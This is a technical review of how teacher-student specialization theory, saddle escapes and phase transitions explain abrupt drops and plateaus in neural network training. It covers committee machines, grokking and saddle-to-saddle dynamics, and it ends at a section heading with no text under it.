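# How far teacher-student specialization theory explains abrupt transitions in neural network training

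## What specialization theory says and what it assumes

Specialization theory describes mathematically how a neural network's hidden units, the elements between its input and its output, start out nearly alike and come to compute different things. Physicists developed it in the 1990s using statistical mechanics. Its best-known result is that a small network's error can fall quickly at first, then barely change for a long time, then fall again once the hidden units differentiate.

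People have since seen similar curves in larger networks. Small networks trained on arithmetic tables show grokking, in which accuracy on unseen test examples rises long after accuracy on the training examples has become nearly perfect. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, sometimes train for many steps at an almost constant loss (the measure of error that training lowers) and then improve sharply. On some tasks, such as adding long numbers, language models score near chance up to a certain size or stage of training, and their scores climb steeply beyond that point. The 1990s mechanism may be at work in some of these cases, or the curves may just have similar shapes.

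### The teacher, the student and the overlaps

The theory has two networks, a teacher and a student. The teacher has fixed weights and produces the labels. The student starts from random weights and is trained to reproduce those labels. In the standard version, both are soft committee machines, which are two-layer networks that output the plain sum of their hidden units' activations (some papers use an average). Their output weights never change.

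The input ξ is a vector of N numbers. Student unit i has a weight vector Jᵢ, computes the pre-activation xᵢ = Jᵢ·ξ, and outputs g(xᵢ), where g(x) = erf(x/√2) is an S-shaped curve running from −1 to 1. Teacher unit n computes its output the same way, with weight vector Bₙ and pre-activation yₙ. The student has K units and the teacher has M. The loss on one example is half the squared difference between the student's and teacher's outputs, and the generalization error is the average of that loss over all possible inputs.

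Training is online, or one-pass: each example serves for one step of gradient descent and never returns. With learning rate η the step is

Jᵢ → Jᵢ + (η/N) δᵢ ξ, where δᵢ = g′(xᵢ) × (teacher output − student output).

A student with two hidden units and 10,000 inputs has 20,000 weights, and following them all would explain little. The theory follows the overlaps instead, which are inner products between weight vectors, in a normalization where a teacher vector has length one whatever the input dimension:

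- Rᵢₙ = Jᵢ·Bₙ, between a student unit and a teacher unit
- Qᵢₖ = Jᵢ·Jₖ, between two student units
- Tₙₘ = Bₙ·Bₘ, between two teacher units, which stays fixed

With two student units and two teacher units, that leaves seven changing numbers, four in R and three in Q. Physicists call these order parameters, meaning a few quantities that summarize the state of a very large system.

### Why seven numbers are enough

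The loss depends on the input only through the pre-activations. If the components of ξ are independent Gaussian variables with mean zero and variance one, then the pre-activations are jointly Gaussian, because each is a weighted sum of those components. Their means are zero, so their distribution is fully determined by their covariances, which are the entries of Q, R and T. Saad and Solla write out this distribution in *On-Line Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks*. The generalization error and every other average over inputs in the calculation are therefore functions of the overlaps alone.

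The other half of the argument concerns the training step. Taking the inner product of the step with Bₙ shows that one example changes Rᵢₙ by (η/N) δᵢyₙ. For Qᵢₖ there are two terms of the same kind and a third, (η²/N²) δᵢδₖ ξ·ξ. Since ξ·ξ is close to N, the third term is also of order 1/N. So a single example moves an overlap by very little, it takes on the order of N examples to move it noticeably, and over that many independent draws the random part of the movement averages out. Measure time as α, the number of examples divided by N, and let N go to infinity. In this thermodynamic limit the overlaps stop fluctuating and obey ordinary differential equations:

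dRᵢₙ/dα = η ⟨δᵢyₙ⟩

dQᵢₖ/dα = η ⟨δᵢxₖ + δₖxᵢ⟩ + η² ⟨δᵢδₖ⟩

The angle brackets denote averages over inputs, so the right-hand sides depend only on the overlaps and the equations form a closed system. With the erf activation, the averages have explicit formulas, which Saad and Solla used in *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks* to analyze students and teachers of any fixed size. Biehl and Schwarze published on the same problem in 1995, and the review *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks* credits both pairs with the deterministic equations.

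The physicists' derivation was heuristic. In *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*, Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019) proved that over any fixed interval of α, the expected gap between the actual overlaps and the solution of the equations is at most a constant divided by √N. The equations also closely matched single training runs with N = 784 and a four-unit teacher, including the plateau.

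### A run with two units

In one example, a teacher has two perpendicular weight vectors of length one, and a student has two units and small random weights. A student with all its weights at zero would have a generalization error of 1/3.

The error drops fast at first. The labels correlate most simply with the direction B₁ + B₂, which raises both teacher activations at once, and gradient descent turns both student vectors that way. They approach a point where all four student-teacher overlaps equal 1/√6, about 0.41, and all the entries of Q equal 1/3. The two student units now compute nearly the same function. By Saad and Solla's formula, the error at this point is 0.0116, so the student has already removed more than 96 percent of the error it would have with zero weights. For larger matched networks the remaining share rises, but only to about 4.5 percent. In the model, then, the plateau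 comes after most of the error is gone, and the abrupt late transition removes the last few percent.

The student then enters the symmetric plateau, a stretch of almost constant loss during which all student units overlap equally with all teacher units. A saddle point, where the gradient is zero but some direction lowers the loss, keeps the student there. Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, trace this saddle to permutation symmetry, meaning that exchanging two hidden units together with their incoming and outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged. Two units with identical weights have identical values of δ, so they receive identical updates and stay identical. Only a difference that was already there, or the noise of individual examples, can separate them.

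The student leaves the symmetric plateau along the direction in which unit 1 gains a little overlap with B₁ and loses the same amount with B₂, while unit 2 does the opposite. This difference grows because, as unit 2 turns away from B₁, it reproduces less of the first teacher unit's contribution, and the gradient pushes unit 1 further towards B₁ to compensate.

R is the matched overlap, between a student unit and the teacher unit it comes to copy, and S is the unmatched overlap. The difference R − S measures specialization, the state in which different student units have distinct overlaps with different teacher units. On the plateau, R − S is close to zero. At the end of training, R is 1, S is 0, and the error decays exponentially to zero. Either student unit can end up matching either teacher unit, and chance differences in the starting weights determine which.

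### How long the plateau lasts

Near the saddle, the asymmetry R − S grows exponentially at a rate λ. For two units, Saad and Solla's linearized equations give a time constant of about 15.2/η, so λ is about 0.066η. The same equations, applied to two identical student units, show that the student approaches the symmetric point nine times as fast as it leaves.

The starting value of the asymmetry follows from geometry. A random vector in N dimensions is almost perpendicular to any given direction, and its overlap with that direction is typically of order N^(−1/2). Specialization is complete when R − S is of order one. So the delay solves

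N^(−1/2) × exp(λα) ≈ 1, which gives α ≈ ln(N)/(2λ).

The delay is 4.6/λ for N = 10,000 and 6.9/λ for N = 1,000,000, so a hundredfold increase in input dimension makes the plateau only 50% longer in units of α. The number of examples grows much faster, because each unit of α stands for N examples. At η = 0.1, the delay is about 7 million examples for N = 10,000 and about a billion for N = 1,000,000.

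This estimate drops constants of order one. *Analyzing Neural Scaling Laws in Two-Layer Networks with Power-Law Data Spectra* (Worschech and Rosenow, 2024) quotes a fuller formula that Biehl, Riegler and Wöhler derived heuristically in 1996. It has the same ½ ln N term, a constant, and a term that lengthens the wait when the initial weights are smaller. Worschech and Rosenow also point out that a run can have more than one plateau.

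The loss near a saddle changes with the square of the asymmetry, so the loss barely changes while the order parameter R − S grows tenfold from 0.01 to 0.1. The visible part of the transition is roughly the last tenfold growth, which takes 2.3/λ. That is half of the whole delay at N = 10,000 and a third of it at N = 1,000,000, so the transition gets sharper relative to the delay as the network grows, but only logarithmically. The famous published curves look more abrupt than this partly because Saad and Solla drew the initial overlaps from between 0 and 10⁻¹². Random weights would reach that degree of symmetry at around N = 10²⁴, and starting there stretches the delay to about 27.6/λ.

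The derivation of the logarithmic delay is also slightly awkward, because it puts a finite-N starting asymmetry into differential equations that hold in the limit of infinite N. In that limit the starting asymmetry is zero, and a student that starts perfectly symmetric never specializes under the averaged equations. The theorem of Goldt and colleagues does not quite cover this case, since it applies to a fixed range of α and the delay grows with N.

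Barber, Saad and Sollich (1996), in *Finite-size effects in on-line learning of multilayer neural networks*, calculated how a finite input dimension affects the accuracy of the averaged equations. Fluctuations around the equations are largest at the onset of specialization, so the equations are least reliable at the moment most relevant to this report. The fluctuations also grow with the symmetry of the initial weights. In an example with two student units and one teacher unit, keeping the finite-size correction to the error below 10 percent required an input dimension above about 25η from an uneven start and above about 50,000η from a more symmetric one. At η = 0.1, these thresholds are about 3 and 5,000 inputs. The equations still work well for large input dimensions and ordinary random starts.

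### What the derivation assumes

Five assumptions carry most of the weight.

1. *The inputs are Gaussian, with independent components.* This is what lets a handful of covariances stand in for the whole distribution. Yoshida and Okada (2020), in *Data-Dependence of Plateau Phenomenon in Learning with Neural Network*, argue from the central limit theorem that the pre-activations become Gaussian for other inputs too when N is large, but correlated inputs bring in additional order parameters. Real data also have structure beyond their covariances. Networks tend to use means and covariances before higher-order statistics, a tendency known as distributional simplicity bias.

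2. *Every example is fresh.* The averages in the equations treat the next input as independent of the current weights. In multi-pass training, which reuses examples, the weights already carry traces of the input that comes next. Online learning also has no gap between training error and test error, since every training example is a new one. Grokking consists of such a gap, so the standard equations cannot even express it.

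3. *There are few hidden units.* K and M stay fixed while N goes to infinity. With extensive width, meaning a number of hidden units that grows in proportion to N, the overlaps are no longer a short list.

4. *The student can match the target.* The usual target is realizable, that is, noiseless and exactly reproducible by some setting of the student's weights. It is also a multi-index target, one that depends on the input only through a few projections (here y₁ and y₂; with one projection it is single-index).

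5. *The system is infinitely large.* The equations ignore fluctuations, with the consequences just described.

The fourth assumption includes an implicit choice about the target's shape as well as its size. The student finds the direction B₁ + B₂ immediately because the erf teacher has a linear component, which some other targets lack. For a single-index target, the information exponent is the lowest degree at which the target has a nonzero coefficient when expanded in Hermite polynomials, the natural polynomials for Gaussian inputs. The higher the exponent, the longer online gradient descent takes to find the target's direction. Leap complexity extends this idea to targets that depend on several directions. It is the largest number of new directions, counted with degree, that the learner must find in a single step. The generative exponent is the version of the information exponent for a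 learner that can first transform the labels.

When the student and teacher have different numbers of units, the end of training changes more than the plateau does. If the student has too few units, Saad and Solla found similar stages, but the error never reaches zero. If it has too many, the outcome depends on how the outputs are scaled. In the original scaling, the surplus units shrink to zero. Richert, Worschech and Rosenow (2021), in *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning*, rescaled the outputs and found that every student unit then specializes. Four student units learning from a two-unit teacher, for example, split into two pairs.

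Some other assumptions get less attention because they are made without comment in the standard papers. One is the choice of activation function. Goldt and colleagues trained five student units on a two-unit teacher and saw clear specialization with the S-shaped activation. With ReLU, which outputs zero for negative pre-activations and the pre-activation itself otherwise, all the student units kept some overlap with the teacher units. This difference matters because modern networks mostly use ReLU or its relatives. Theorists have begun to analyze ReLU networks directly. *The Role of the Learning Rate in Layered Neural Networks* (Citton, Richert and Biehl, 2025) derives order-parameter equations for a particular ReLU network at any learning rate.

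The length of a plateau depends on the training rule as well as on the architecture and the task. *Functional optimization of online algorithms in multilayer neural networks* (Vicente and Caticha, 1997) derived the update that lowers the error fastest per example. In its simulations, the plateaus were far shorter with this update than with ordinary gradient descent.

### The argument in premises

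The claim that specialization explains abrupt transitions in modern networks needs four things to be true.

1. Modern networks have a symmetric state, in which units that could differ behave alike.
2. Training takes the network to that state, or close to it.
3. Leaving the state causes the jump that people observe.
4. The theory's assumptions are harmless, so that what holds in the solvable model holds roughly in the real network.

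The first premise is easy to satisfy. Permutation symmetry is exact in any layer of interchangeable units, including the attention heads of a transformer (the parallel components that move information between positions in a text). Settings with identical units therefore exist in all these networks, but that is little evidence that training ever goes near them.

The literature is divided on the second premise. *Learning time-scales in two-layers neural networks* (2023) notes that random initialization typically places a network close to the symmetric regions of weight space. But Yoshida and Okada start from the observation that plateaus seldom occur in recent practice, which they illustrate with a small ReLU network trained 100 times on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They allow that such runs may contain plateaus too low to notice. If so, the second premise could still hold,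 but the plateaus would be a poor explanation for a conspicuous jump.

The third premise is causal, so a curve of the right shape cannot establish it, but it can be tested directly in the teacher-student model. Barber and colleagues added a term to the loss that pushes the hidden units to have different lengths, which breaks the symmetry from the start. In their example of two student units and one teacher unit, the collapse into the symmetric phase disappeared and the error fell much sooner. A comparable experiment on a modern network would have to find the units that are supposed to be symmetric, separate them early, and check whether the timing of the jump changes. It would also need a substitute for R − S, which cannot be measured without a teacher.

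"Harmless" in the fourth premise is ambiguous, because a change of assumption can preserve the mechanism but not the timing. For example, a better training rule can leave the symmetry in place and still remove most of the delay. The timing can also look right for the wrong reason, since any quantity that grows exponentially from a small random start has a logarithmic delay. In the equilibrium theory in *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines*, hidden units specialize at a critical sample size, and training time plays no role. A delay that grows like ln N is therefore weak evidence for specialization on its own. Much stronger evidence would be units that are interchangeable before the jump and distinct after it, and that begin to separate while the loss is still flat.

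## Phase transitions, saddle escapes and gradual changes that look abrupt

Researchers call at least three different things abrupt. The first is an equilibrium phase transition, in which the typical trained network changes at a critical amount of data. In a plot of a network property against the amount of data, each point represents networks fully trained on a fixed set of examples, and the curve has a singularity (a jump or a kink) at the critical amount. The second is a saddle escape, which happens to a single network during training. The third is a crossover, a fast change that stays smooth however large the network becomes.

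The plateau in the two-unit example ends when the student escapes a saddle. The student's error drops abruptly even though it always trains on fresh examples and so has no fixed training set whose size could be critical.

### How steady growth looks like a jump

Suppose that a quantity p grows at the rate p(1 − p). The growth is exponential while p is small and levels off as p approaches 1. The solution is the logistic curve

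p(t) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p₀)/p₀) e^(−t)),

where p₀ is the starting value. From p₀ = 0.0001, p passes 1% at time 4.6, 50% at 9.2 and 99% at 13.8. On an ordinary plot the curve looks flat for the first third of that stretch and then shoots up. But nothing special happens at any moment: the odds p/(1 − p) grow by the same factor, about 2.7, in every unit of time.

Starting from 10⁻⁸ instead moves the halfway point to 18.4, while the climb from 10% to 90% still takes 4.4 units of time. If we plot time as a fraction of the time to the halfway point, the climb narrows from 48% to 24%, and it approaches a vertical step as p₀ goes to zero. The committee machine's transition also sharpens relative to its delay, because larger networks start closer to zero.

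At finite size, a saddle escape also produces a smooth curve. It differs from other smooth changes in that the network starts near a saddle. A jump can also appear without a saddle, for example when a test gives no partial credit and so hides early progress.

### The committee machine at equilibrium

In the equilibrium theory, a student trains on P fixed examples, with random noise in its updates, until the distribution of its weights stops changing. The probability of a weight setting is then proportional to exp(−β × total training error), where β is the inverse temperature. A smaller β means more noise. As β goes to infinity, the probability concentrates on the weight settings with the lowest training error.

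*Phase transitions in soft-committee machines* works out the limit of small β. There the probability that the student has a given set of overlaps is proportional to exp(−N × F), with

F = (βP/N) × generalization error − s.

The entropy s measures how many weight settings have a given set of overlaps. Unspecialized settings are far more numerous, but specialized settings can have a much lower error. With few examples, the entropy dominates and typical students are unspecialized. As the number of examples P increases, the error term grows relative to the entropy, until typical students are specialized.

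The shape of F determines whether R − S grows continuously or jumps. In a continuous transition, the minimum of F at R = S flattens and is replaced by new minima next to it, so R − S grows from zero. In a first-order transition, a separate specialized minimum forms some distance away. At the critical point, this minimum becomes the deeper one and the typical value of R − S jumps. The old minimum can survive as a metastable state, which is less probable but hard to leave.

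In *Hidden Unit Specialization in Layered Neural Networks*, Oostwal, Straat and Biehl (2019) reproduced the calculation for S-shaped units and extended it to ReLU. When β is small, only the product βρ matters, where ρ = P/(NK) is the number of examples per student weight.

| Activation | Hidden units | Transition | Critical βρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-shaped | 2 | continuous | 23.7 |
| S-shaped | 5 | first-order | 46.6 |
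| S-shaped | many | first-order | 69.1 |
| ReLU | 2 | continuous | 6.1 |
| ReLU | 10 | continuous | 6.2 |
| ReLU | many | continuous | 2π ≈ 6.28 |

The critical values are not comparable between activations, because multiplying an activation function by a constant shifts them.

With two S-shaped units, swapping R and S leaves F unchanged. *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines* attributes the continuous transition to this extra symmetry, which larger committees lack. With five units, the specialized minimum appears at βρ = 44.3, becomes the deeper one at 46.6, and coexists with the unspecialized minimum until 62.8. In large committees, the unspecialized state lasts until βρ = 4πK, which for 100 hidden units is about 18 times the critical amount of data. Oostwal and colleagues found that even beyond that point, a poorly generalizing state with R below S persists however much data is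 added. The earlier calculation had missed this state.

ReLU committees with three or more units also lack the swap symmetry, yet their transition is continuous, so the number of units alone does not determine whether the transition is continuous. They too have a competing state with R below S, but it generalizes almost as well as the properly specialized one because max(0, x) = x + max(0, −x). A student unit that points the opposite way from a teacher unit can therefore reproduce that unit's output, as long as the other student units supply the linear part x.

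ReLU also changes how much specialization can reduce the error. In a large ReLU committee, the unspecialized error is 0.091, which is 27 percent of a random student's error. For S-shaped units, the corresponding share is 4.5 percent.

### ReLU at lower temperatures

Small β means heavy noise, which is unlike ordinary training. Ahr, Biehl and Urbanczik, in *Statistical Physics and Practical Training of Soft-Committee Machines*, dropped this restriction for large committees of S-shaped units and again found a first-order transition. Afanah and Rosenow (2026), in *Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation*, did the same for ReLU and found a continuous one, at the critical ratio

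ρ_c = 2π/β + (π − 2)/2.

This gives 6.85 examples per weight at β = 1, 1.20 at β = 10, and 0.57 in the limit β → ∞. For small β the first term dominates and agrees with the value of 2π in the table. Just above ρ_c, R − S grows like (ρ − ρ_c)^(1/2). The error falls in proportion to ρ − ρ_c, so the error curve has a kink at ρ_c but no jump.

Both calculations use the replica method, which averages over training sets by considering n copies of the student and then letting n go to zero. This step is standard in physics but not rigorous. Afanah and Rosenow assume that N and K go to infinity and that K/N goes to zero. Their teacher is noiseless and has as many units as the student, its weight vectors are perpendicular, and every student weight vector has a fixed length. They also assume that all copies of the student are equivalent (replica symmetry), but they did not check whether the replica-symmetric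 solution is stable. Finally, they assume that every student unit has the same overlap R with its own teacher unit and the same overlap S with all the others, which rules out states in which only some of the units have specialized.

The continuous result may not hold at low temperature. In Afanah and Rosenow's formula, the prefactor of the square-root growth shrinks to zero as β goes to infinity, so the expansion cannot determine the kind of transition in that limit. In *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting*, Pérez Ortiz, Nwemadji and colleagues (2025) found that the ReLU transition is continuous at β = 10 but discontinuous near zero temperature. They used weight decay, a penalty on large weights, instead of fixing the length of the students' weight vectors. Near zero temperature, the specialized state competes with a memorization state,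 in which students trained on the same data come to resemble each other but not the teacher. Practical training usually aims for a very low training error, so the unsettled low-temperature case is probably the more relevant one. Transformers involve comparable choices, such as softmax or linear attention (two rules for weighting the positions in a text), and these may matter as much.

### What infinite size contributes

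In a finite network, the average overlaps vary smoothly with temperature, without a jump or kink. One forms as N grows because of the factor exp(−N × F). Near a first-order transition, the log odds of finding a specialized student are N times the difference in F between the two states, and that difference is roughly proportional to the distance from the critical point. The probability of specialization is therefore a logistic function of the amount of data, with a width that shrinks like 1/N. At a continuous transition, the same reasoning gives a width of order N^(−1/2). A tenfold increase in N thus narrows a first-order transition tenfold and a continuous one about threefold, while a crossover keeps a finite width as N grows.

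Infinite size also makes metastable states permanent. A finite network can escape one by crossing a barrier, but the barrier's height grows with N, so the escape time grows exponentially with N. A saddle has no barrier, and in a small committee the escape time grows only like ln N. Doubling N roughly squares the escape time from a metastable state but adds only 0.35/λ to the escape time from a saddle, where λ is the growth rate of the asymmetry. This logarithmic growth depends on having few hidden units. For networks whose width grows with the input dimension, *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (Zhou, Barbier and Goldt, 2026) estimates an escape time that grows roughly as a power of the width, still much slower than exponentially.

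Much of the equilibrium theory holds even in quite small networks. *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines* includes simulations with N = 50 and four hidden units. In the specialized phase, the student-teacher overlaps split into two groups, with about three small overlaps for every large one, as the theory predicts. Ahr and colleagues trained students with N = 150 and ten hidden units by stochastic gradient descent, reusing a fixed training set. Most plateaus matched one of the two predicted states, specialized or unspecialized. Some fell in between, which they attributed to the system's small size.

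### Telling the three apart

A steep curve at a single size is compatible with all three explanations, so Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran tests at different sizes in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*. They trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo a prime p, kept the architecture fixed, and treated p as the size of the system. They varied the fraction of the addition table in the training set and used 50 random seeds per setting. Their order parameter m measures how strongly the variation in the network's internal representations is concentrated in five directions.

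The transition in m became sharper as p grew. They then computed a Binder cumulant, 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩/(3⟨m²⟩²), which describes the shape of the distribution of m across seeds. At a phase transition, the curves for different sizes should cross at a common point. The crossings clustered at a training fraction of about 0.39 in a broad sweep and 0.42 in a finer sweep with primes up to 397. They also measured the variance between seeds. Its peak should keep growing with size at a phase transition and level off at a crossover, and a growing peak fitted the data clearly better.

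This is good evidence against the simplest kind of crossover, but Bi and colleagues compared the growing peak with only one formula for a peak that levels off. Their size variable, p, is the size of the task, and the network's width stays constant, so their large-p limit is not the thermodynamic limit of specialization theory. Training stopped after 40,000 steps, so a network that would have changed later counts as one that never changed. If the delay gets longer as the training fraction shrinks, this cutoff could produce a fairly sharp boundary by itself.

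The same tests can be applied to parameters other than the amount of data. *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* (2026), for example, maps how the phases of a solvable model depend on step size and initial weight variance.

Near a first-order transition, the two states should also coexist, with some runs in each and two peaks in the distribution of the order parameter. Bi and colleagues found that the Binder cumulant became negative at the largest sizes, which suggests a first-order transition, but the distributions had only one peak. Their data therefore neither confirm nor exclude the first-order theory of grokking that some physicists have proposed.

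A more direct test is to look for hysteresis, meaning that the final state depends on where the network started. Pérez Ortiz and colleagues trained students with ten hidden units and 500 inputs using Langevin dynamics, a noisy form of gradient descent that samples the equilibrium distribution if it runs long enough. They started some students near the teacher and others at random weights. With S-shaped units, the students that started near the teacher were specialized somewhat below the equilibrium threshold, while those that started at random specialized only above it. In a short run, a saddle can produce the same result, because a student with random initial weights may not have left the symmetric state yet. Repeating the test at several values of N would help distinguish the two explanations, since the time to leave a saddle and the time to leave a metastable state grow so differently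 with N. For a network without a teacher, one could start from weights trained on more data and continue training on less.

If a jump in training reflects an equilibrium transition, sampling and ordinary training should both change at about the same amount of data. In the experiments of Pérez Ortiz and colleagues, gradient descent reached the specialized state only at about 2.3 examples per weight for ReLU and 2.5 for S-shaped units, well above the equilibrium thresholds. Ahr and colleagues had warned of such a gap. Their plateaus matched equilibrium states, but they could not work out which temperature corresponds to a given learning rate, so they could not use the theory to predict where the transition would occur in training.

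Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, found a case in which the equilibrium transition occurs and the training transition does not. Their network compresses six features into two dimensions, where the features' weight vectors form polygons. When they sampled networks from the equilibrium distribution, the typical shape changed from a pentagon to a hexagon somewhere between 600 and 700 examples. Gradient descent on 1,000 examples went from four-sided shapes to pentagons, but they never saw it reach the hexagon. They conclude that neither kind of transition has to accompany the other. They conjecture that jumps in training usually have an equilibrium counterpart, although their analysis was inconclusive for two of the jumps they observed.

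## Two causes of plateaus: interchangeable units and small initial weights

The committee machine stalls because its hidden units become nearly identical. A network with a single hidden unit can stall too if its initial weights are very small. Both plateaus end when the network escapes a saddle, and the loss curves can look the same, so a plateau in a large network could have either cause or both.

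### Two minimal examples

If all the student's weights start at zero in the committee machine with two student units, the student outputs zero for every input, but the averaged gradient is not zero. It moves both student vectors towards B₁ + B₂, and every student-teacher overlap starts to grow at the rate (√2/π)η, about 0.45η. Zero weights are therefore not a saddle of this network. At that rate the overlaps would reach their plateau value of 0.41 by α ≈ 0.9/η, whereas the asymmetry R − S takes 15.2/η to grow by a factor of e once the student is on the plateau. Each student vector has a squared length of 1/3 on the plateau, so the weights are not small there either. For M teacher units, Richert and colleagues give a squared length of 1/(2M − 1), which shrinks as M grows but never reaches zero.

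The other example is a linear network with one input x and one hidden unit. Its output is vux, and both weights, u and v, are trainable. The target is x itself, which has variance one, so the loss is ½(1 − uv)². Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps,

du/dt = v(1 − uv) and dv/dt = u(1 − uv).

Each weight's gradient contains the other weight as a factor, so when both are close to zero, both change slowly. If both start at ε, their product p = uv follows dp/dt = 2p(1 − p), which is the logistic equation of the previous section at double speed. With ε = 0.01, p doesn't reach the halfway point until time 4.6, so the network has a plateau even though it has no interchangeable units.

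Freezing the output weights distinguishes the two causes. With v frozen at 1, u approaches 1 exponentially and the linear network's plateau disappears. The committee machine has a plateau even though its output weights are always fixed. The height of the plateau also helps distinguish the causes. The linear network plateaus at its initial loss, while the committee machine plateaus after removing most of its error.

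The scale of the initial weights is less useful for telling the two causes apart, because smaller weights lengthen both plateaus. Dividing the initial weights by ten lengthens the linear network's plateau by 2.3 units of time. In the committee machine, it also divides the initial asymmetry by ten, which lengthens the plateau by 2.3/λ, where λ is the growth rate of the asymmetry.

### Saddles inherited from narrower networks

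Suppose a network with one hidden unit has trained until its gradient is zero, but one unit is too few to fit the data. If we add a second unit with the same input weights and split the old output weight v between the two units as γv and (1 − γ)v, the network computes the same function and makes the same errors. The gradient of each output weight depends only on those errors and the unit's activation, so it is still zero. The gradient of each unit's input weights is the old gradient times γ or 1 − γ, so it is also zero.

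The construction works for any γ, so a fixed point of the narrow network becomes a line of fixed points in the wider one. In *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons*, Fukumizu and Amari (1999) proved this for networks with H − 1 and H hidden units and pointed out that such lines can cause plateaus. Under mild conditions, these fixed points are saddles.

The committee machine's symmetric plateau lies at a point of this kind. For small η, the one-unit network has a fixed point where the unit has output weight 2 and a weight vector of squared length 1/3 along B₁ + B₂, even if the output weight is trainable. Splitting this unit into two copies, each with output weight 1, gives the plateau's two identical student units.

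Wide networks have many of these points. Brea, Simsek and colleagues (2019), in *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles*, showed that merging any two units in a layer leads to one, and that it lies in a flat region with at least as many dimensions as the next layer has units. A layer of 100 units has 4,950 pairs to merge. But Brea and colleagues reached these points by deliberately pulling two units together while minimizing the loss over the other parameters, so their experiments show that the saddles exist but don't show whether ordinary training goes near them.

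Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, extended the construction to any layer that adds up contributions from units of the same form. The units can be hidden neurons, convolutional kernels (small filters that slide across an input) or attention heads. A redundant unit does not have to be a duplicate. Fukumizu and Amari had already described idle units, and Zhang and colleagues added parallel and mixed ones:

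- an idle unit, with zero weights, if zero weights produce zero activation
- a parallel unit, whose input weights are a multiple of an existing unit's, if multiplying the input weights multiplies the activation by the same factor (for ReLU, the factor cannot be negative)
- a mixed unit, whose weights combine those of several existing units, if the activation is linear in the weights

Zhang and colleagues then trained six kinds of network from small weights. The saddles they reached during training had idle, parallel or mixed units. None was of the general duplicated kind that specialization theory relies on.

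The output weights explain much of this difference. In the committee machine, where the output weights are fixed and equal, both units receive the same update while their weights are near zero. The gap between them therefore stays the same while their common part grows, and they reach the plateau almost equal. In a two-layer linear network with small trainable weights in both layers, each unit grows in proportion to its own weights. A unit that starts twice as large as another along the growing direction stays twice as large, so the units end up parallel but unequal.

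Noise may bring duplicated units back. Sato, Tsutsui and Fujiwara (2020) analyzed stochastic gradient descent in Fukumizu and Amari's model and found that noise can make parts of the redundant region attractive, which makes learning far slower than it is under gradient descent without noise. Zhang and colleagues' theory uses gradient flow, which has no noise.

### From saddle to saddle

Redundancy also persists during training. Under gradient flow, equal units stay equal, idle units stay idle, and parallel units stay parallel if their output weights are in the same proportion as their input weights. Each of these conditions defines an invariant manifold, a set of weight settings that training cannot leave once it is exactly inside. On such a manifold, a network with 50 units may act like a network with one or two. Zhang and colleagues call this smaller number the effective width.

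In saddle-to-saddle dynamics, a network leaves a saddle of effective width h along a path close to a manifold of effective width h + 1. It then settles near the best solution on that manifold, which is another saddle. The loss falls in steps, and each step adds one or a few effective units. Zhang and colleagues proved that the fixed points and manifolds exist for networks of any depth. Their account of how training moves from one saddle to the next covers two-layer networks and is partly heuristic. Theorists have proved the full sequence only for diagonal linear networks, a very simple class.

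Training stays close to a manifold only if some part of the weights grows much faster than the rest. Zhang and colleagues found two ways this happens.

Linear networks learn different directions at different times, and every unit takes part in each step. Each direction is a separate linear relationship in the data, and its strength is a singular value of the input-output correlation matrix. From small initial weights of order ε, all units grow along the k-th direction like exp(sₖt), where sₖ is its singular value. When the strongest direction reaches order one, the next is still of order ε^(1 − s₂/s₁). For ε = 10⁻⁶, that is 0.001 if s₂ is half of s₁, but 0.25 if s₂ is nine tenths of s₁.

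When a unit's activation is quadratic in its weights, the separation is between units. Linear self-attention, which is attention without the softmax, is an example because each head multiplies its key weights by its query weights. A simple version of the dynamics is dv/dt = v². A unit that starts at 0.01 reaches 1 at time 99, when a unit that started at 0.008 has only reached 0.038. Under exponential growth, the second unit would have reached 0.8 by the time the first reached 1. A slightly larger initial value therefore lets one unit finish growing while the others are still small.

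Zhang and colleagues tested the two mechanisms by changing one thing at a time:

| Change | Linear network | Linear self-attention |
|---|---|---|
| More units | little effect | shorter plateaus |
| Equal singular values | only the initial plateau remains | shorter plateaus, but they remain |
| Larger random initial weights | shorter plateaus | shorter plateaus |

Extra attention heads help because the largest of many random starting values lie closer together. But in the committee machine with Richert and colleagues' rescaled outputs, the plateau lengthens in proportion to the number of student units, apparently because the rescaling shrinks each unit's updates. Varying the width is therefore a useful test only if the experimenter also tracks how the outputs scale.

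In another test, a linear network starts from large weights that are nearly low rank, so its many units act like a few. The initial plateau disappears because the network no longer starts near zero, but later plateaus still occur. A small value in the next component to be learned is therefore enough for a plateau, even when the weights overall are large.

The mechanism also appears with real images. Zhang and colleagues trained two-layer linear and ReLU networks with 1,000 hidden units to tell pairs of handwritten digits apart, starting from weights of about one millionth. The middle plateau was longer for 3 and 5, which are hard to distinguish, than for 0 and 1. In the linear network, the singular values that govern this plateau are 1.38 and 3.90, respectively.

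### Why tanh networks are different

Tanh is nearly linear around zero, so a two-layer tanh network with small weights initially behaves like a linear one, and its units line up along one direction. That alignment lies on an invariant manifold in a linear network, but generally not in a tanh network. Doubling a tanh unit's input weights does not double its output, so two units whose input weight vectors are parallel but differ in length compute functions of different shapes, and gradient descent can start to separate them immediately. Zhang and colleagues conclude that nothing guides a tanh network to the saddle with one effective unit, and that such networks probably lack saddle-to-saddle dynamics in general.

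The committee machine, the original model of specialization, uses the erf activation, which has nearly the same shape as tanh. The model is therefore close to the case that the broader theory excludes, and its plateau depends on units being equal, not merely parallel.

### How long small weights delay training

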